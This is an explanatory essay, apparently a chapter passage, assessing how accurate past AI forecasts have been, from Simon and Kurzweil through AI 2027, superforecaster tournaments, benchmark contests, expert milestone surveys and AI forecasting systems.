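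Even if the finding that experts and non-experts look equally far ahead had been correct, it would not have shown that they were equally accurate. Suppose an expert said "40 years" in 1960 and "20 years" in 2010, and a non-expert said "20 years" in 1960 and "40 years" in 2010. Both made one 20-year and one 40-year prediction, but if AI arrives in 2030, the expert's errors are 30 years and zero, while the non-expert's are 50 and 20.

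### Forecasts whose deadlines have passed

A more direct test is to take well-known people's forecasts and see what happened by the stated date.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | 30 years late | Settled by a public match |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed | Plain from events |
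| Good, 1962 | Intelligent machines cause an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed | Plain from events |
| Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer matches the brain's computing power | 2010 | Early, on his estimate of the brain | Published computer speeds |
| Moravec, 2000 | Household robots comparable to a lizard | About 2010 | Doubtful | No agreed test |
| Vinge, 1993 | "The technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | 2023 | Missed | Plain from events, if "means" includes knowing how |
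| Kurzweil, 1999 | 147 forecasts | 2009 | 86% right, or under half | Himself; volunteers |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A second set of forecasts | 2019 | More than half false | Volunteers |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning outperforms radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | First date missed | AI Forecast Ledger; partly Hinton himself |

Simon was one of the founders of AI and later won a Nobel prize in economics. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, read Simon's 1960 sentence in context and doubts that it refers to full human-level AI. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. But people can keep a comparative advantage even if machines can do every job, as long as the machines are more useful elsewhere. The context makes Simon's forecast about employment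 less extreme, but his claim about what machines would be able to do was still wrong.

A famous prediction attributed to Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, may not be his. Darrach quoted him in a 1970 article as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years", and writers still use the line as an example of hype. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser doubts the article's accuracy because it contains so many errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was too optimistic.

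Good kept revising his date. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given eight years before.

Moravec was right about the growth of computing power. He estimated that the brain performed about 10 trillion operations a second, and the fastest supercomputers passed that speed by 2002, but no program with human abilities ran on them. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which takes predictable amounts of work and money, from progress that depends on new insights. A forecast based on computing power is sound only if its author can show that building AI takes only grind, and Armstrong and Sotala found that predictors often didn't show this.

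Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030, and the later date has not yet passed.

Kurzweil's record depends heavily on who grades it. In 2010 he reviewed the 147 forecasts he had made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and counted 127 as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers whom Armstrong later recruited through LessWrong, a website where many readers took the singularity seriously, judged fewer than half to be true or mostly true. Some of the difference comes from vague wording. Kurzweil had written that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and a grader must decide whether every chip in a phone counts. Other forecasts were clearer, such as the false prediction that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to a computer.

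The volunteers who assessed the forecasts for 2019 were harsher still, judging more than half of them plainly false. Accuracy naturally falls over twenty years, but the drop matters for Kurzweil's claim that steady exponential trends allow people to date future technologies. His best-known forecast, that a computer will convince judges in conversation that it is human (the Turing test) by 2029, is still open.

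Hinton's forecast was within his own field, and he was very confident in it. He told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed. In 2025, Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of scans, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He knew a great deal about recognising images but had no special knowledge of the rest of a radiologist's job, which includes talking to other doctors, performing procedures and taking legal responsibility.

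### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Kokotajlo's 2021 post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, has a much better reputation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got everything right, but then lists some exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen.

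The assessment isn't independent, because the blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and was introducing it to readers. It also lacks a comparison with other people who followed AI closely in 2021. They might have predicted much the same things, but few of them wrote down their expectations in such detail.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe AI advancing from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later because they thought it quite possible that AI would take much longer. The AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median. This comparison makes forecasters seem to have changed their minds even if they have not.

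In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 from its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

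The 65% figure gives equal weight to each category of prediction, such as revenue or computing power. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, because seven of them concerned measures of computing power, most of which grew roughly on schedule. The score for the length of programming tasks that AI can complete is 104% using the group's model, or 66% using the graph it originally published, which contained an error. The score for how much AI speeds up AI research is low mainly because the group lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025.

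The group also found most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace, though it admits that some were easy to get right because they were already true when the scenario came out. It had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now thinks the lead was two months at most.

In the scenario, published in April 2025, the leap to superintelligence begins about 1.75 years after publication and ends about 2.75 years after. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 1.75 / 0.65 ≈ 2.7 years and end after 2.75 / 0.65 ≈ 4.2 years, or in late 2027 and mid-2029. The group then moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expects growth in computing power and staff to slow.

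This method assumes that the later part of the scenario is right about everything except its timing. The predictions for 2025 mostly extend existing trends, but the later leap depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research, so accurate predictions for 2025 are only modest evidence for the scenario's predictions for 2027.

Kokotajlo's own forecasts have moved in both directions. His group's timelines grew longer during 2025, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists, by their definition, when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. One reason for the earlier date was that AI was improving faster on METR's measurements than he had assumed. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, also impressed him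 so much that he lowered his estimate of the ability an automated coder would need.

### Sceptics who were wrong

Sceptics have made bad predictions too. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that only a program with general intelligence would be able to beat everyone at chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That year the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. Nineteen years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

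Hofstadter's mistake resembles one that many optimists had made. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the first AI researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect. They expected mastering chess to lead to general intelligence, while Hofstadter thought a program would need general intelligence to master chess. Deep Blue was evidence against both views.

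The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to AI, judged the field's prospects better than many of its leaders did. In a 1965 report for RAND, he argued that the AI methods of the time would not produce general intelligence. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak but concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers had hardly responded to it, and they enjoyed Dreyfus's defeat by a chess program in 1967. Muehlhauser is not sure he would have recognised that Dreyfus had the better judgment without fifty years of hindsight.

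Like Hut, more recent forecasters have often underestimated progress. The blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts, including his own from March 2025, with the next 18 months of progress. He found that he and AI experts had expected too little, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Events the leaders predicted in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

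AI Forecast Ledger gives a very different impression. By August 2026, it had judged five of the 12 forecasts it follows, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Besides Hinton's, the failures were Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, all by the end of 2025. The site judges forecasts by their deadlines, so an event that happens a few months late counts as a miss, just like one that never happens. Todd looks at how far off the timing was, so company leaders can look quite good by his measure and unreliable by the site's.

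Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", which it described as matching Nobel prize winners in most fields, would exist by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at around 6%, using a more precise definition than Anthropic's, and gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all.

### Famous forecasts are not a sample

We can't use these cases to estimate how often experts are right, because people remember forecasts that were striking or came from someone famous. AI Forecast Ledger says it records the "loudest" ones. Muehlhauser notes that most early publications on AI contain no predicted dates, and that doubters may have had less reason to write one down.

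AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* illustrates a further bias with a hypothetical example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and expect AI in different decades. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The others will probably leave it out, so anyone who collects predictions from the books will find only the early dates.

Large collections of forecasts have similar problems. Muehlhauser examined the 65 forecasts left after AI Impacts cleaned Armstrong and Sotala's data. About 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Much of the collection therefore reflects whom the collectors knew or where they looked.

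A 1972 survey is a better guide than Simon's and Good's famous forecasts to what the profession expected in its early decades. The AI researcher Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. The post *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the answers of 63 of them. One said 10 years, 16 said 20, 20 said 50, and 26 said more than 50. No computer had reached that level by 2022, so 37 of the 63 (59%) were too optimistic. Most were still less optimistic than Simon and Good, since only 17 expected it within about 20 years, roughly the timescale of their forecasts.

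Muehlhauser later looked for longer forecasting records outside AI. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) concludes that most forecasts of ten years or more were too vague to judge or didn't include how confident the forecaster was, and that few could be compared with a simple baseline. All three problems affect Kurzweil's record. Getting almost half of a set of ten-year forecasts right might be impressive or poor, depending on how many an ordinary reader of technology magazines would have got right.

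### When expert judgement can be trusted

Psychologists had reasons to expect poor AI timelines before anyone collected them. In 1992 James Shanteau compared professions and found that weather forecasters and livestock judges, among others, make good judgements, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, among others, often do not. He attributed much of the difference to the nature of their tasks. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skilled intuition of firefighters, tried to settle their differences. They agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition, however confident the expert is, only if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback.

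Armstrong and Sotala combined these findings into a list of conditions. The table applies several of them to a forecast of human-level AI and to a much nearer-term question.

| Good judgement is likelier when | Date of human-level AI | Best score on a named test next year |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback is available | None until it arrives, perhaps after the forecaster's death | Within a year |
| The task repeats | It happens once | New models and tests appear every few months |
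| Experts agree on what they are judging | Definitions differ | The test has fixed rules |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only for parts of the question | Past scores and spending are on record |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |

Armstrong and Sotala thought that only the last condition clearly favoured AI timelines. A weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow learns the answer the next day and has thousands of chances to improve. Someone who predicts at 30 that AGI is 40 years away may get one answer, at 70, too late to learn much from it. Twenty more years of training neural networks would not help, because researchers would learn whether their programs work, not whether their dates are right.

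Some long-range forecasts can still be useful under these conditions. AI Impacts notes that experts can predict some things extremely well, such as the outcomes of chemical reactions, and that it had not investigated how bad "poor" judgement is in practice. The average of many forecasts may be informative even when most individual ones are wrong by decades.

Forecasters can improve the conditions for accurate prediction by splitting a large question into parts and making interim predictions, as *AI 2027* did with revenue and test scores. The number of operations a computer will perform per dollar in three years is fairly regular and has a long history of data. The length of software task that an AI agent can complete next year is also fairly regular, although its history is short and the measurements become unreliable for the longest tasks. Questions about whether a new insight will be necessary,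 and when someone will have it, meet hardly any of the conditions for accurate prediction. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will solve a famous problem, even though they know exactly what the problem is.

Prompt feedback shows forecasters their errors while they can still learn from them, though it doesn't guarantee accuracy. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster scored the predictions she had registered in December 2024 for the end of 2025. She had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and far too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. She learned within about a year which assumptions to change, whereas Simon would have had to wait until 1980. Forecasting tournaments that score probabilities now provide this feedback for many questions about AI.

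Success on short-range predictions may not carry over to long-range ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores for 2025. But someone who thinks the tests measure little of what matters can expect scores to rise rapidly and still expect human-level AI to arrive late. Next year's scores could show that this person understands the trend, but not whether they are right about the tests.

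## Do AI experts forecast AI progress better than trained forecasters or a trend line?

Psychologists compared experts with other forecasters in politics long before anyone did so for AI. Starting in the mid-1980s, Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to give probabilities for future events, and by 2003 he had more than 80,000 forecasts. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that the experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple statistical rules such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. They were hardly more accurate inside their specialities than outside them, and the ones journalists quoted most tended to do worst. However, they easily beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing on each subject. Some knowledge helped, but knowing more than a well-informed reader added little accuracy.

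Tetlock then looked for people who could do better. In 2011 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began a four-year forecasting tournament on geopolitical questions, such as who would win a foreign election. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers and gave some of them an hour's training in probability and common biases. Each year it picked the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters, and put them on teams together. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project beat the tournament's official control group by 60% in the first year.

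The evidence that superforecasters beat experts is weaker than people often assume. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) reviewed the studies and found strong evidence that top forecasters do better than the public and simple models, but little evidence that they do better than experts. The most famous claim is that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The study behind that claim didn't use a pool made up only of superforecasters, and it compared the forecasting project's best method of combining forecasts with the analysts' internal prediction market. When the project used a prediction market too, the gap was small, so much of the 30% may come from the way each side combined its forecasts.

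Big Think points out that Tetlock's results on politics may not carry over to AI or biology. No specialist can observe the millions of voters who decide an election, but an AI researcher may already have seen the system that will set next year's record.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to run, put AI experts and superforecasters in the same contest from June to October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters and half were experts, either on AI, biological, nuclear or climate risks or on threats to humanity in general. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes four stages in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024):

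1. Participants gave their own forecasts before seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, who argued and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

All participants had to forecast the main risks to humanity. They also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, on subjects such as AI progress, and could answer more. They had to explain their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words.

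*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that the organisers planned to award prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030 once those dates had passed. Participants couldn't wait until 2100 for a prize, so on distant questions the organisers rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say. This method gives people a reason to think hard, but it can't reward someone for being right when everyone else is wrong.

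The tournament can't show how well the staff of leading AI companies forecast. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. He had the impression that the organisers had chosen experts for respectable publications on some catastrophic risk. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI, and only five answered a question about AGI. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cites drop-out rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the experts who finished may have been unusually committed to the subject.

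### What the first scores showed

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The comparison covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be scored by mid-2025, counting each date as a separate question. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public who had answered the same kind of questions did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly equivalent to ranking third from the bottom in a class of a hundred.

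Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts were closer. Four questions concerned AI test results. Three were about scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level that AI systems reached in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. The Brier scores, where lower is better, treat each result as a yes-or-no question.

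| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25 on every row, better than either group. That comparison is a little unfair, because the same strategy would do badly on the many striking possibilities that don't come true. Still, the experts forecast these four results poorly, and the superforecasters did worse.

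The Brier score understates how much the two groups differed on the Olympiad. The experts gave a gold medal an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so their scores were (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84 and (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95, both near the worst possible score of 1. But the experts thought the medal was nearly four times as likely, and that difference could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to prepare for an unlikely event.

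Four results are very little evidence, and these four are not independent. Three are language-model exams and two of the four are about mathematics, so the rapid improvement of language models after 2022 explains most of the surprise. A group that was slightly more optimistic about language models overall would have come out ahead on all four. If progress had stalled in 2023, the superforecasters could have won all four by being less optimistic. The two groups may also have disagreed mostly about how fast models would improve, because their 2030 forecasts for the three exams hardly differed.

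The climate questions suggest another reason to doubt that the AI experts had special insight. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and climate experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and climate experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts in both fields expected more of the technology than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts' accuracy may therefore reflect enthusiasm for their field rather than knowledge of it, though the climate and AI experts were different people, so these results don't prove a common bias.

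### The trend line and the crowd

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. On average, individual forecasters beat neither. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change or a continued trend works well on such questions.

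Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right kind of person. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals were, a difference over five times the largest gap between groups. Suppose three people give an event chances of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of about 0.12, while their median forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, they average about 0.52 and the median scores 0.49. The median does better either way in this example because extreme forecasts worsen the average score more when they are wrong than they improve it when they are right. Still, there was only weak evidence that the tournament's medians beat the no-change algorithm, and none that they beat the trend line.

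Anyone who forecasts with a trend line has to choose which trend to extend. When researchers introduced the MATH test in 2021, the best model scored about 7%. They plotted scores against model size, found that accuracy was rising very slowly, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms rather than just larger models. A little over a year later, a Google model scored 50.3%. Google had started from a large language model, trained it further on mathematical writing, and had it write out its working. Someone who had extended a broader trend, such as the total computing power and effort going into language models, might have expected a larger jump. Choosing between the two trends takes knowledge of the technology, so forecasting with a trend line still requires expertise.

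### Accuracy now and beliefs about later

One purpose of the tournament was to learn whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about the distant future. If the most accurate forecasters had agreed about the risk from AI, that would have been a reason to share their view. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were close to zero for every long-term risk, and none was statistically significant.

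Short-range accuracy may still matter despite this result. A score on a few dozen questions depends partly on luck, which weakens any measured correlation, and most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. But at present, a superforecaster's record on elections or an expert's record on test scores isn't grounds for trusting that person about 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's mind in four months of argument.

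The superforecasters' long-range answers were also not always consistent. Hadshar describes a survey held just after the tournament, in which 78 of them gave their views without discussion or prizes. They gave a median chance of 3.8% that world output would exceed its previous annual peak by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only 3% that this would happen by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so at least some of them contradicted themselves. They also gave AGI a median chance of 13% by 2070. During the tournament, they had given a chance of about 21% that Nick Bostrom would declare that AGI existed by 2050, twenty years earlier. The definitions differed, but the gap suggests that wording affects even people skilled with probabilities.

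Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. Commenters on the announcement discuss an experiment in which members of the public estimated the risk of human extinction either as a percentage or as odds of one in some number. The estimates given as odds were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute suspected that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the differences between the two groups.

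The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he has, their Brier scores will be about 0.98 and 0.83. If he hasn't, they will be 0.0001 and 0.008, a difference that will hardly show in an average, so a single question like this can hurt the superforecasters' relative score much more than the AI experts'. Big Think reports an estimate that it will take 10 to 20 years even to begin to learn whether people who forecast the near future accurately also forecast the distant future accurately.

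### Benchmark contests

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, make good forecasting questions because they have fixed rules and quick answers. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks for June of every year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a test of recognising actions in videos, and a test of classifying images altered to fool the program.

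The forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 7% to about 13% by June 2022 and to 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt thought 52% was surprisingly high and doubted that his own range would have reached 50%. The Google model scored 50.3% in June 2022, three years before the forecasters expected a score near that level.

Sarma and colleagues cite this contest as evidence that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. The first year's evidence about the experts was only anecdotal. Steinhardt says in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that he and the experts he had spoken to had expected too little progress. He then registered his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU in 2023 and compared them with others. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did best, slightly ahead of Steinhardt's. The AI experts from the Forecasting Research Institute's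 tournament came third, its superforecasters fourth, and the Hypermind forecasters last.

People who know AI did better in that ranking, but it again covers only two questions, and two of the four panels came from the tournament already described. Metaculus's first place also shows that a crowd of amateurs can match specialists. Some of its users follow AI closely as a hobby, so the same person can be a trained forecaster and know about AI. Steinhardt and the later panels also had an advantage over the Hypermind forecasters because they predicted after seeing the surprising results of 2022.

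Forecasters have since become more accurate about benchmarks, at least when predicting one year ahead. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 with that year's results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The median was also about right for a test of AI research tasks. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result, after a correction, was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 62% and models reached 82%. The forecasts for FrontierMath, OSWorld and Cybench were all too low, but the errors were far smaller than those of 2022.

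FrontierMath scores were easier to forecast for people who had heard that OpenAI's o3 had recently reached 24%, because they could start from that figure instead of the previous best published score of 2%. Knowing the latest result seems to have helped forecasters more than any general theory of AI.

### Milestones in the surveys

AI Impacts' surveys allow a larger test of researchers' forecasts, because they ask when AI will reach specific milestones, such as writing a good school essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded 32 milestones from the 2016 survey as of early 2023, using the date by which researchers had given each a 50% chance of happening. By his count, these dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others, so the errors did not lean towards optimism or pessimism. Researchers had been 90% sure of only one milestone that AI failed to reach in time,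 which was beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. They had predicted that AI would be able to write high-school history essays in 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right.

The 2022 survey used the same questions but produced much less accurate forecasts. Nine milestones had been reached by early 2023, all sooner than its respondents expected, and eight of them before the date by which respondents gave even a 10% chance of success. Some had been reached before the survey. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five of the others about three months after the survey closed, when respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

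The timing of the test explains part of this contrast. Less than a year after a survey, only early arrivals can be observed, so a count of nine early and none late was almost bound to lean that way. The number of extreme misses is stronger evidence. Eight of the 32 milestones beat their 10% dates, when about three at most should have done so that soon if respondents had been well calibrated. But language models caused most of these misses, so again they amount to far fewer than eight independent mistakes.

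Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years rather than a date, putting easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten, and very hard ones about fifty, whatever year it was. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later. Someone who always said "six years from now" would have moved it by six years, and someone with a fixed date in mind wouldn't have moved it at all. On this account, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because AI did manage the medium-hard tasks about six years later.

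Researchers predicted the order in which AI would master tasks no better than they predicted the dates. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted order and the actual one, so these forecasts would have been little help to a company or school that needed to know which abilities to prepare for next.

Experts in the fields that AI is entering have also underestimated its progress. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the specialists did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving before 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The specialists knew what makes virology difficult, but their training was of limited use for predicting how quickly language models would learn it. The institute's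 monthly panel of 339 experts should eventually provide many more scored questions of this kind.

### Where forecasters expected too much

AI has progressed more slowly than some forecasts predicted, so not every forecast should move earlier. In 2016 researchers expected AI to beat the best Angry Birds players by 2020 and robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. Neither had happened by early 2023, and when AI Impacts asked again in 2022, researchers still expected AI to succeed at Angry Birds sooner than at any other task. In Steinhardt's contest, progress was slower than forecast on one test, classifying deliberately altered images. This worried him because that test measures reliability, while the others measure ability.

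A Metaculus tournament with cash prizes provides similar evidence. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of AI publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The analyst warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. There are exceptions to this pattern. For example, Astral Codex Ten notes that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive AI training run to cost $35 million by 2024, but a leak in 2023 put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million.

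Forecasts that proved too optimistic were mostly about machines that handle objects, systems that have to be reliable, and effects outside the laboratory, while those that proved too pessimistic were mostly about exams. METR's trial with programmers fits this pattern, since experts expected existing tools to save far more time than they did. If the pattern holds, someone who has correctly predicted test scores may still be too optimistic about what will follow from them. The evidence is patchy, though, and a few years of good progress in robotics could break the pattern.

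AI may also be harder to forecast than most subjects. Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. It compared the site's forecasts with a formula that uses only how often something has happened before. The forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions but by 0.88 on those about AI. Metaculus may have asked more difficult questions about AI, or its users may know more about other subjects.

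### AI systems as forecasters

Developers have begun to build AI systems that make forecasts. These systems can read more news than any person and answer thousands of questions at little cost. They are hard to test fairly on past events because their training data may include the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) argues that such leaks have led to overly optimistic claims. A search restricted to old articles may also return one with later updates. The choice of questions can reveal answers too, because a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can be scored today only if it has already happened.

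*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) adds that developers' estimates of when a model's knowledge ends may be inaccurate, and that developers have financial reasons to exaggerate. The paper introduced ForecastBench, which tests models only on events that haven't happened yet. Metaculus runs a similar series with quarterly cash prizes. Models can't have memorised the answers, but the questions may be about unimportant subjects. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), ForecastBench includes questions about professional chess players' ratings, and the Metaculus series has questions about podcast rankings. A system could do well on these by noticing that rankings seldom change much in a week.

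The best AI systems now forecast almost as well as the best people. *AIA Forecaster* reports that its system equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the consensus on busy prediction markets. Mentat's *The forecasting gap, in Brier points* put the best model on ForecastBench about 0.017 Brier points behind superforecasters in spring 2026, though the page is anonymous and its figures need confirming. A gap of that size is roughly the difference between giving 67% and 70% to events that then happen. According to the page, it equals about a year of improvement at the current rate.

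In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* put people and machines on one scale, loosely based on Metaculus results. The author guessed some of the numbers, partly with the help of AI.

| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Saying 50% every time | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best general AI model without extra tools | 20 |
| Combined forecast of a crowd | 25 |
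| Best specialised AI forecasting system | 30 |
| Professional superforecasters | 35 |
| Samotsvety, a leading forecasting team, in ideal conditions | 40–50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

Forecasters disagree about how far machines can surpass people at forecasting. Daniel Reeves argues that people may already be near the limit, because much of the future depends on chance. In 2010 he and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on cinema takings. Astral Codex Ten replies that sports leagues deliberately make matches hard to predict, for example by limiting what teams can spend. On Metaculus, where most questions concern world affairs, professional forecasters beat someone who always says 50% by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the equivalent margin in the sports data. The author gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters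 will far surpass the best humans.

Even then, the gains might look modest. In an Astral Codex Ten example, a prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen. Under three rough guesses about the limits of forecasting, the best possible AI would give it 54%, 56% or 62%. An improvement of that size would be valuable to someone who forecasts many events, but it wouldn't settle an argument about any one of them.

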